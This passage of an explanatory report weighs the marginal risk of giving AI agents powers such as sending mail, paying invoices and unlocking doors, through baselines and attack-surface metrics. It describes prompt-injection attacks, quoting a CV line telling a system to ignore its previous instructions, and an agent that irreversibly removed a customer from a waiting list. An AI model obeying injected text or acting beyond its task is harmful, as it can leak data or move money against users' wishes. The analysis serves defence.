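# Judging the Marginal Risk of Giving AI Agents New Powers to Act

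## New powers for AI agents and what marginal risk means

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it read from and act on systems outside itself. With an email tool, for example, it can send a message that a chatbot could only draft. People now run agents that edit files, write and execute code, book appointments and move money. Krebs on Security (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on its user's own computer. Whoever decides whether to give an agent a new power has to judge how much risk it would add. This marginal risk is the expected harm with the new power minus the expected harm in a stated baseline, the situation used for comparison.

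Suppose a firm uses an AI agent as an office assistant, and the agent can read the staff calendars and a shared mailbox that anyone can write to. It summarises messages, spots clashing meetings and tells the office manager what needs an answer, but it cannot change anything. The manager would now like it to send mail, pay suppliers' invoices, or unlock the building's doors for visitors, and can grant each power separately.

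### How text becomes an act

No agreed line separates agents from other AI software. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University, treats the difference as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans and adapts on its own, and the more directly it acts. Direct action matters most for the office manager. A chatbot that suggests hacking tactics affects the world only if its user acts on them, while an agent can carry out the intrusion itself.

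The model itself produces only text. A layer of ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, does the rest. Suppose the assistant has a tool for sending mail:

1. The scaffolding puts a description of the tool into the model's input, next to the manager's request and the relevant messages.
2. The model writes out a structured request containing the tool's name, a recipient and the words to send.
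3. The scaffolding picks up that request and passes it to the mail program, which sends the message with an access key that the firm has stored.
4. The result returns to the model as more text, and the model continues from there.

This sequence can run without a person unless someone has built in a stop for approval. The mail server handles a message the model composed the same way as one the manager typed. The agent can also have physical effects without a robot body. Toner and colleagues point out that software confined to the internet can hire people through an online platform or order goods to an address. An agent can also operate an electronic door lock over the network.

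Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tools offered by servers. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public MCP tools and sorted them by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. The assistant's mailbox reader is a perception tool, and a function that compares calendars for clashes would be a reasoning tool. Sending mail, paying and unlocking are actuation powers, abilities to change something outside the model, and it takes an action tool to confer them. (Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% in the 16 months to February 2026.)

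Action tools also vary widely in breadth. Some do one thing, such as transferring a cryptocurrency. Others let the agent use a mouse and a web browser. If the bank's website and the door system's control page both open in that browser, a manager who grants "use of the computer" has granted all three powers under discussion, and probably many that nobody has listed.

Stein calls the set of actions an agent can take in the world its *action space*. This is distinct from autonomy, which depends on how often the system has to stop and ask. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a closely related term, *affordances*, for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an AI system's environment offers it. For example, a mail account is an affordance, and the actions it allows include answering a supplier, writing to the whole staff and forwarding a contract to a stranger. The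 *Playbook* recommends thinking through each of these actions, and any others the account allows, before granting it.

So a safety test of the model alone cannot settle whether the assistant should have a new tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes judging the whole configured system: the model, the software around it, the environment it works in, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing which commands the model can use can change what happens, even if the model itself stays the same.

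### Prompt injection, permissions and least privilege

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes an AI system that a recruiter uses to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble attempts to manipulate a person more than simple commands to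 override instructions.

Defences against prompt injection have improved, though Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI considers the problem unlikely ever to be fully solved. By mid-2026, The Decoder had reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate (the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. That rate is low, but an attacker can send more than 15 emails to a firm whose agent reads its mailbox.

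Permissions are the authorisations that determine which actions an agent may take through its affordances. In the *Playbook*'s example of the difference, an AI system may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to publish, or have permission to publish but no way of reaching the site. The office assistant could have a mail account that sends only to colleagues. However, an agent can end up with authority that nobody meant to give it, because tools inherit credentials and network access from the machine they run on, as Goel (2026) describes in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*.

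Least privilege is the principle that a program holds only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict adherence to it critical. Its examples of excessive permissions include a calendar bot that sees everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and a mail assistant that can write to any inbox. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) turns the principle into a procedure. Each tool carries a risk level, low for tools that only read and medium or high for those that send, delete, share, pay or update. The agent cannot see a medium- or high-risk tool until the required authorisation is on record. This is a sensible start, but a tool's level stays the same whatever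 other tools the agent has, even though a payment tool is surely more dangerous in an agent that reads strangers' mail than in one that reads nothing from outside the firm.

### Marginal risk as a difference

The term marginal risk came into AI policy largely through debate over open foundation models, whose trained weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, past studies had not clearly assessed this added risk.

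The same idea carries over to an agent's powers. Let S be the set of powers the agent already holds and t the new one. Then

marginal risk of t = R(S with t) − R(S)

where R adds up the ways things can go wrong over some period, say a year, each weighted by its probability:

R(S) = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first kind of mishap, h₁ is the harm it would do, and so on for each kind on the list. The list includes accidents as well as attacks, so it is broader than Kapoor and colleagues' definition.

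Marginal risk depends on both S and t, so a payment tool has no single risk value. The marginal risk can be negative if the new arrangement replaces something riskier, such as a banking password shared among many employees.

It also helps to see where a change in the total can come from. If the new power moves one mishap from probability p and harm h to p′ and h′, its contribution to the difference is

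p′h′ − ph = (p′ − p)h + p′(h′ − h)

The first term on the right is the effect of the mishap becoming more likely, and the second is the effect of it becoming more harmful. A mishap that was impossible before contributes its full p′h′. An argument that the assistant's new power will not make break-ins more frequent addresses only the first term.

To fill in the formula, the manager needs to make several separate judgements. One is whether the baseline, R(S), describes the firm as it is today or as it would be if an employee did the job. People disagree about this. Another is exposure, meaning how much the tool enlarges the attack surface, the set of points through which an attacker can send data into a system, take data out or control it. Stein notes that an agent with access to the open web meets more injected instructions, and that an agent can act on them only if it has the tools to do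 so. The read-only assistant can already mislead the manager with a false summary, but it cannot send the contract to anyone.

That example already involves interaction, since the danger of sending mail depends on what the assistant can read. Risk also depends on attackers' incentives, including what the new power is worth to a thief and what resources the thief needs to use it. The agent's own errors matter too. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can misbehave badly with no adversary present. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

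Severity is how much harm follows once someone or something has misused the power, and it depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the act. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential letter once a competitor has read it, and relocking a door does not recover stolen laptops.

Safeguards lower the probabilities or the harms, and the manager should count them only to the extent that they work. *RATION* (2026) describes a safeguard that draws up rules for each task from past runs and the user's request. A monitor then checks every tool call against those rules. In the paper's example, a scheduling task may use the calendar tools, but the monitor blocks an injected email because the recipient is not authorised. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and the manager needs to know the difference between two residual risks.

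### The argument from existing weakness

Some people would tell the manager not to worry much, because criminals already send fake invoices to accounts departments, steal email passwords and follow employees through the front door. If a thief can already get the money or enter the building in these ways, the assistant only adds another way to do it. Kapoor and colleagues make the same kind of argument about open models. They argue that the marginal risk is low in some cases where experience with earlier digital technology shows what to expect, such as automated searching for software flaws.

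Writers who are much more worried about agents still agree that many of the risks are not new. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, exposed to many of the same threats. Goel traces many of the risks to excessive authority rather than new vulnerabilities. In practice, a firm that spends a month debating the assistant but doesn't fix its own weak passwords has probably made itself no safer.

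The opposing view is that a new power can give attackers an easier route or make the outcome of an existing one worse. On the second point, David C argues that when a system calls tools, an injection attack can, at worst, do as much harm as giving the attacker those tools directly. The joint guidance describes a similar scenario, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's permissions, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed each step. The scenario is an illustration, not a recorded incident, so it shows that the route is possible but not how often attackers would take it.

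An injected instruction can take less effort per target than a fake invoice. The invoice has to persuade an accountant, whereas an attacker who finds wording that gets past a model can send it to every firm with the same assistant. Stein makes the related point that many agents run on the same few models, so even without an attacker, a fault in one model affects every agent that runs on it.

The two camps are partly talking about different quantities. The claim that the systems are already easy to break into is about R(S), and a large R(S) does not make the difference small. The difference is close to zero only if attackers can already do the same harm with no more effort, expense or danger to themselves, and the agent's own mistakes add almost no risk. Sometimes both conditions hold. For example, a firm that never locks its front door takes on hardly any new risk with an assistant that can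 unlock it. But if the weak point is the mailbox password, a thief who has it can read the firm's mail and write in its name but cannot draw on its bank account. Once an assistant pays invoices based on what it reads in that mailbox, the stolen password may be enough to take the money.

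## Choosing the baseline

The same payment tool can look safe or dangerous depending on what the office manager compares it with. Suppose the assistant, once it could pay suppliers, would cost the firm £5,000 in an average year, with £3,500 lost to theft and £1,500 to the assistant's own mistakes. The manager could subtract any of at least five baselines from that total.

| Baseline | Yearly loss in the baseline | Marginal risk of the payment tool |
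|---|---|---|
| The same assistant without the tool | £0 | +£5,000 |
| A clerk who pays the same invoices today | £4,000 | +£1,000 |
| Theft by the routes criminals already have, leaving out mistakes | £3,000 | +£500 |
| A clerk before modern AI, when fake invoices were less convincing | £2,500 | +£2,500 |
| A competitor's assistant that already pays invoices | £7,000 | −£2,000 |

Someone selling the assistant would probably quote the last row, and a nervous auditor the first.

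### Five baselines for one payment tool

Comparing the assistant with itself before the grant follows the formula for marginal risk most directly, since S is the set of powers it already holds. But the £0 in the table counts only losses that pass through the assistant. Without the grant, a clerk pays the suppliers, and the £4,000 in losses that pass through the clerk is already part of the firm's risk. Comparing the whole firm before and after the grant therefore lowers the marginal risk from £5,000 to £1,000. The lower figure is better for a decision about the firm, but it depends on the clerk giving up access to the bank account when the assistant gains it. If the clerk keeps a password for emergencies, thieves have two routes to the money, and part of the £4,000 stays in the total.

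An assistant poses different risks from a clerk with the same permission. A clerk can ring the supplier about an odd request, and pays perhaps thirty invoices a day. An assistant that has misread an instruction could pay hundreds before anyone checks. A manager who has, or could buy, an ordinary script that pays only invoices matching a purchase order should compare the assistant with that too. Instructions hidden in an email can affect the assistant but not the script, because the script does not interpret the text.

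In the table, fake invoices and stolen passwords already cost the firm £3,000 a year. Comparing losses from theft alone gives an increase of only £500, partly because it leaves out the assistant's own mistakes.

A baseline from before modern AI counts part of today's fraud as added by AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such a baseline to model attacks ranging from phishing to espionage, first assuming that attackers get no significant benefit from AI and then that all of them use it fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach, with estimates that draw on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. The comparison does not work in the same way for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, since these have no history without AI. This baseline suits a government that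 wants to know how AI as a whole has affected crime. It is less useful to the manager, because refusing a payment tool would not return the firm to the conditions that existed before modern AI.

A competitor's product is a useful baseline for a firm that has already decided to buy an assistant and is choosing between two, but it doesn't help a firm decide whether to let an assistant make payments at all.

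Whatever the baseline, the manager should state the increase in pounds or percentage points rather than as a percentage of the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The payment tool raises the loss by a quarter compared with the clerk. A door tool that doubled a £50 risk would look worse in relative terms, although it would add only £50.

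### Six steps from the debate over open models

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises a policy brief in which Bommasani, Kapoor and others urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues then turned that advice into six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Applied to the payment tool, the steps run as follows:

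1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it might be a fraudster who can send email but cannot break into the bank.
2. Establish the existing risk, such as how often fake invoices already get past the clerk.
3. List the existing defences. The firm may have a spam filter, the bank may check new payees, and the clerk may ring suppliers.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defences. If the clerk no longer handles invoices, for example, nobody makes the phone call.
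5. Work out how easily the firm could defend itself against the new risk, perhaps with a spending limit.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step allows hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of comparing an open release with a restricted one, and warn that the analyst must then examine the restricted release's defences too, since these also fail. Likewise, a manager who assumes the clerk rings every supplier should check whether the clerk does.

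The existence of an older way to do the same harm does not settle how much risk a new tool adds. Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for two kinds of misuse that were already possible with older tools, and reached opposite answers. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated search for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could run the same tools first. Better models could overturn that judgement, since it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but someone with no expertise could now use a fine-tuned model to make them of a specific person.

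As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the six steps also provide no way to weigh risk against benefit, account for dangers that nobody has thought of, or get separate organisations to coordinate. If the payment tool adds £1,000 of risk and saves the clerk 300 hours a year, the manager still has to decide whether the time saved justifies the added risk.

### Measuring against 2023 or against competitors

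AI developers face the same choice of baseline when they decide whether to release a model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and warned that under a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe because it adds little risk, while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it gets too high.

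Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. A developer that holds to a 2023 standard may fall behind less careful rivals, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers. The standard also goes out of date as threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For the office, for example, if the bank starts checking every new payee, a comparison with last year's payment process overstates what thieves can do now.

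The most contested practice is comparing a model with a competitor's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a clause could let a developer lower its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

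There is some reason for such clauses, because one company's expensive safeguard may protect nobody if a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely verify this, because it would need to know what a rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and what would happen if it weakened its own. Misuse would stay at the same level only if bad actors knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. Accidents are simpler, because the harm from bad health advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it.

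The competitor comparison seems even weaker for agents that pay invoices. One badly guarded chatbot might be enough for every criminal who wants its advice, but a thief who can trick a rival's payment assistant can steal only from that rival's customers. If a second supplier drops its approval step because the first has none, the thief can steal from the second supplier's customers too.

Williams and colleagues also describe a race to the bottom, in which one company's defection leads the others to lower their safeguards. They illustrate a possible legal problem with a hypothetical worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines and develops a disease that exposure at any two of them would have caused. Each mining company could truthfully claim that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

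Anthropic has since changed its policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company used to start from a high level of required safeguards, with a clause that let it lower them if competitors did not match them. Since February 2026 it has started from a lower level, and adopts certain stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. It now publishes reports that assess both overall and marginal risk. When a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund prefer the new policy to keeping the old clause, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that an increase in risk was small when it wasn't. But they worry that the change makes the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely.

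The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses more than one baseline. It justifies making some safeguards depend on competitors by arguing that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. But when it defines a model that could replace scarce weapons experts, it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Using two baselines for two purposes is fine as long as readers can tell which one each claim uses.

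### When nobody has measured the old system

The clerk is the natural baseline for the payment tool, but few firms know how often their clerks get things wrong. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way round this. Their method, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compares a new AI system with the process it would replace when there is no ground truth, meaning no reliable record of the right answers. The record may be impossible to obtain, years away or too expensive, or an organisation may prefer not to collect it. MARIA therefore estimates the difference in risk without first measuring the risk of either system. It covers several kinds of risk side by side, including reliability, security, fairness and cost. The evaluator can draw on three kinds of evidence:

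- Predictability is how far a system gives the same answer when someone runs it again or rewords the input.
- Capability covers measurable performance, such as speed and agreement with human reviewers.
- Interaction dominance comes from games between the systems with automatic scoring, such as trying to change each other's stated beliefs.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two on an organisation that scores applications. Two people rate each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a threshold, such as one point. The proposal was to replace one of the two initial raters with a language model. The evaluators had each application scored ten times and reworded and reordered the inputs. Human and model scores were both stable, though the model was slightly more sensitive to rewording. But the model agreed with people less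 than people agreed with each other, the number of cases going to a third reviewer changed, and scores shifted slightly in a direction that might favour large vendors. The new process was faster but, unlike the old one, was open to prompt injection.

The manager could use this method by giving the same old invoices to the clerk and the assistant and examining every case where they disagree. This would catch many differences in ordinary errors but reveal little about theft, because old invoices contain few attacks designed for an AI model. Consistent results can also be misleading, since a system can make the same mistake every time.

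The larger difficulty is that Chen and colleagues accepted the human process in their case study as tolerable and assumed that AI would not bring new kinds of risk that overwhelm the existing safeguards. With a payment tool, the manager needs to find out whether the second assumption is true. Regarding the first assumption, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many of the human and automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified. Showing that an AI system is no worse than one of them is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

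Transport engineers have dealt with this problem by limiting which baselines count. The European rule GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"), requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Global Railway Review describes comparison with an equivalent reference system as one accepted method in rail, and an explicit risk estimate as the fallback. French law has a related rule, GAME, which requires a new system to be at least equivalent overall. *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to apply GAME to driverless road vehicles. An older STRMTG guide traces the legal duty to follow GAME in urban guided transport to a 2003 decree.

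Several of the 2025 guide's conditions would change the argument about the office:

- The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record. Matching an unsafe system does not justify putting a new one into service.
- It must be of the same type as the new system, so a driverless shuttle has to stand comparison with another driverless system.
- The comparison must take account of improvements in engineering practice since the reference system's design.
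- Even if only one component changes, the safety case must cover the whole system.
- A weakness in one place can be offset by a gain elsewhere, but the operator cannot claim credit for passengers who give up more dangerous ordinary road transport.

An operator with no suitable reference can carry out a detailed risk analysis instead. Under rules like these, neither a human clerk nor a payments process that lost money to fake invoices last year would qualify as a baseline. The manager would also have to assess the payment tool together with the mailbox that feeds it. Since few AI assistants have a good two-year record of paying invoices, the manager would probably have to do the detailed analysis.

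GAME does not transfer perfectly to AI agents, because the guide covers the safety of passengers and bystanders and leaves cybersecurity to a separate analysis. Two years without an accident is fairly good evidence that brakes are safe, but two years without a theft is weaker evidence that an assistant is secure, because thieves may start looking for a way in once enough firms use it.

### The "already vulnerable" argument, step by step

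The claim that the payment tool adds little because the firm is already easy to rob can now take a more exact form. It needs four premises:

1. Attackers can already reach the asset by existing routes.
2. The new power gives them no asset, and no kind of harm, beyond what those routes already offer.
3. The new route costs them no less in effort, money or danger than the routes they have.
4. The agent's own mistakes add almost nothing.

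Therefore the marginal risk is close to zero.

The conclusion needs all four premises, but people who make the argument usually offer evidence for the first, which is often true. The second premise fails when a new power reaches assets that the old routes did not. With the door tool, for example, a thief who walks in behind an employee gets into the open office during working hours, with staff around. If the assistant's door system also controls the server room, or works at three in the morning, an attacker who tricks the assistant gains access that walking in behind an employee did not provide, so the conclusion no longer follows even though the front door is still easy to get through.

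The third premise calls for a comparison of the attacker's cheapest routes before and after the grant, and the fourth for evidence about accidents.

Even a second route to the same asset normally adds some risk. Let q be the yearly chance that thieves take the asset by an old route, and p the chance that they take it by the new one. If the two are independent, the chance that they take it at all rises from q to q + p − qp, so the increase is

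p(1 − q)

With q at 20% and p at 5%, the increase is 4 percentage points, so the existing weakness cancels only a fifth of the new risk. It would cancel nearly all of it only if the loss were already almost certain, or if the thieves who use the new route were the same ones who would have succeeded by the old route.

A grant with zero marginal risk makes things no worse, but the arrangement may still be unacceptable. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues this about AI developers, using the example of a laboratory doing dangerous virus research with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. This would not be all right even if another laboratory were just as careless. The post objects that marginal reasoning turns "everyone else is doing it" into policy, when developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

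One commenter said the post misses its target because people who work on advanced AI justify their work by the hope of improving the odds of a good future. The author answered that the post was about the concept's place in institutions, not individuals' motives. The author seems right that the reasoning has entered company policy, given the competitor clauses that Williams and colleagues found, although OpenAI's conditions make its version less permissive than the one in the post.

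A second commenter challenged the author's suggestion that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The commenter imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone. The first such system would have a 10% chance of being safe, and a safe system would protect against later dangerous ones. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The author conceded that the original estimate was too simple, and noted that it works better when the risks are small.

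By the formula above, two developers who each have an 80% chance of building the system make it 96% likely that someone builds it, so a third developer can matter only in the remaining 4% of cases. If each developer's chance were 1%, the third developer would account for almost exactly one-third of the total probability. A firm deciding about payment tools is normally in this second situation, because it does not expect to lose its money every year whatever it does. "We are already vulnerable" is therefore a much weaker excuse for the firm than for someone facing near-certain disaster.

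The moral objection applies only partly to the office. A firm can reasonably choose to risk its own money. It has less freedom to accept a risk when the assistant can send out customers' records, because the customers would bear the harm and nobody has asked them.

### Ten small grants

The post's author also complains that anyone can pass a test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps. Suppose the firm has a rule that no new power may add more than a 2% yearly chance of a serious loss. Over time the manager approves ten powers, each with an independent 1.5% chance of causing one. Every grant passes. The chance of at least one serious loss in a year is then

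1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

or about 14%, seven times the limit for a single grant. The rule failed because each approval became part of the baseline for the next. By the time of the tenth request, the assistant already carries a risk of 12.7%, and the new power raises it by only 1.3 percentage points. The tenth grant therefore looks slightly safer than the first, simply because there are more years in which something else would have gone wrong anyway.

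Splitting a request has the same effect. A payment tool with a 3% chance of serious loss would break the rule, but if it were split into one tool for domestic payments and one for foreign payments, each with a 1.5% chance, both would pass.

The 14% figure assumes that losses from the ten tools are independent, which is doubtful when one model operates them all. If a single flaw in the model caused every loss, the chance of at least one serious loss in a year could be as low as 1.5%, but all ten tools would then fail in the same year. If no two losses ever fell in the same year, the chance would be 15%. The expected number of serious losses is 0.15 a year in each case, so correlation affects how losses cluster more than how much the firm should expect to lose. The expected number would be higher if one tool made another more dangerous.

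The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual growth "risk creep". It can be faster when the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth if developers use existing models as the baseline. Its warning is strongest for open models, because developers cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

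A second, fixed baseline would expose the problem in the office. The manager could keep judging what each tool adds to the current assistant, and also compare the result with the assistant as the firm first installed it. Against that fixed baseline, the second request already brings the total to 3.0%. If the 2% limit applied to the total, as in a risk budget, the manager would have to refuse the new power, withdraw the earlier one, reduce the risk of both, or raise the limit openly.

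## Measuring the attack surface that a tool adds

After choosing a baseline, the manager estimates how many new openings the tool gives an attacker. The manager can list the points that make up the office assistant's attack surface before and after the grant and compare the two lists, which is feasible even though nobody can list every future attack. Computer scientists have put numbers on such lists since the early 2000s, first for operating systems and more recently for AI agents.

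### Counting openings in Windows

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) compares the security of different versions of Windows by counting features that attackers tend to use. Its list, which extends an earlier one by Howard, has 20 kinds of feature, such as open network connections, programs running in the background, and files that anyone can change. A count of known bugs would not show which version was more secure, because it leaves out undiscovered bugs and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one.

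Each instance adds a weight to a total called the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. An open network socket, where a program listens for incoming data, adds 1.0. A background service adds 0.4, plus another 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A single service can therefore add between 0.4 and 2.1.

Windows NT 4.0 running Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3. After the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist, which turns off services and removes unnecessary accounts, the score fell to 395.4. The same exercise lowered Windows 2000's score from 342.2 to 305.1. The lower scores fit what users had seen, since systems locked down in this way escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through IIS in 2001.

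The finding closest to the manager's problem is that switching on IIS raised the attack surface score dramatically on Windows NT 4.0 but only slightly on Windows Server 2003. So the surface that a feature adds depends on the system. NT 4.0 was the more exposed system even without IIS, yet its score rose more. That is a small piece of evidence against the idea that a new opening matters little in a system that already has many.

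Howard and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the total scores. Two systems can get the same score but be vulnerable to quite different attacks, for example if one has fifty openings of one kind and none of another, and the second has the reverse. The researchers thought it more meaningful to compare systems one kind of opening at a time. They also called it a big mistake to use the scores to compare Windows with Linux, because the two have different features and face different threats.

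### Damage divided by effort

The Windows list does not help with software that has no Windows features. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, replaced it with a procedure that works for other programs too:

1. List the resources an attacker can reach. These are *methods*, the program's functions that take data from outside or send data out; *channels*, such as network connections; and *data items*, such as files that both the program and the attacker can use.
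2. Score the damage potential of each. For a method, this depends on its privilege, since a function that runs with administrator rights can do more harm than one that runs as an ordinary user. For channels and data items it depends on their type.
3. Score the effort of each, meaning how hard it is for the attacker to gain the access rights needed to use it. A function open to anonymous visitors takes less effort than one that requires a login.
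4. Divide damage by effort for each resource, and add up the ratios separately for methods, channels and data items.

If d(r) is the damage potential of resource r and e(r) is the effort, the damage potential-effort ratio is d(r)/e(r), and the attack surface is a set of three totals:

(Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i))

where m runs over the methods, c over the channels and i over the data items.

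Suppose a program has two functions that outsiders can reach. One runs as administrator (damage 5) and requires a login (effort 3), so its damage-to-effort ratio is about 1.7. The other runs as an ordinary user (damage 3), but anyone can call it (effort 1), so its ratio is 3. The less powerful function adds more to the attack surface because it is much easier to use.

Manadhata and Wing applied the metric to real server programs, including ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which both transfer files. Wu-FTPD had the larger total for methods, ProFTPD had a slightly larger total for data items, and the two tied on channels. The metric doesn't determine whether methods or data items matter more, so someone choosing between the programs would have to decide that for their own setting.

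They tested the metric by surveying system administrators about whether its ingredients made sense, and by comparing those ingredients with the severity ratings in Microsoft's security bulletins. They also examined patches for the Firefox browser and ProFTPD, and found that most of them reduced the measured attack surface. This is decent evidence that the metric responds to things that matter for security, but showing that programs with higher scores suffer more attacks would require following many programs over time.

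### When the damage is physical

Privilege inside a computer is a poor measure of the harm from unlocking a door. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tamimi and Lee, 2018) adapts the metric to computers that control physical equipment, and measures damage by what happens to the equipment. Tamimi and Lee simulated a local power grid with seven substations and a total flow of about 4,745 kilowatts. They simulated a malicious command to each switch and recorded how much load the grid lost. The command to one switch in substation 5 cut off only 27 kilowatts, while the command to the switch in substation 7 blacked out the whole grid.

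They then traced every path from the outside world to the control centre. Each path includes a connection and the process (running program) that receives its data, and each of these contributes

exposure × impact

to the attack surface. Impact is the sum of the losses an attacker could cause with the data within reach. Exposure takes the place of dividing by effort:

exposure of a connection = 1/(1 + t)

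exposure of a process = M/(1 + u)

Here t is a score from 0 to 10 for the connection's protection, such as its encryption, and u is the number of protections on the process, from 0 to 5. M is the number of functions in the process that send or receive data, which was 14 in this case.

Tamimi and Lee concluded that protecting the process mattered more than protecting the connections. This conclusion follows largely from how they built their formulas. Removing every protection raises a connection's exposure from 0.09 to 1, but the process's exposure from 2.3 to 14. A different scale for M could have given a different answer.

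Their other experiment is more useful for the office. At first, one process could send commands to every substation switch. They then split it in two so that a break-in to either half would reach only some of the switches. The attack surface shrank when both halves had full protection. Similarly, giving the door tool a credential that opens only the front door limits what an attacker can do with the assistant, even if the assistant is just as easy to trick. The manager could measure the impact by the number of doors opened or, better, by the value of what is behind them.

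### Counting the tools an agent can see

Attackers can reach an agent through more than its tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also includes the content an agent reads, the documents it searches, its credentials for outside services, its memory, messages from other agents, and the software packages it relies on. Attacks through some of these routes have longer-lasting effects than others. A malicious instruction in an email may affect only one session, but one that reaches the agent's memory can influence it for weeks.

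In one of the survey's examples, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The project's description contains an instruction to download and run a malicious program, and the assistant has a tool for running commands. A useful measure therefore has to cover both the route by which the instruction reaches the assistant and the tool that carries it out.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* concentrates on the tools. The paper's procedure hides medium- and high-risk tools until they have authorisation, and its authors needed a way to measure how much danger remained visible. At each step of a task they calculate:

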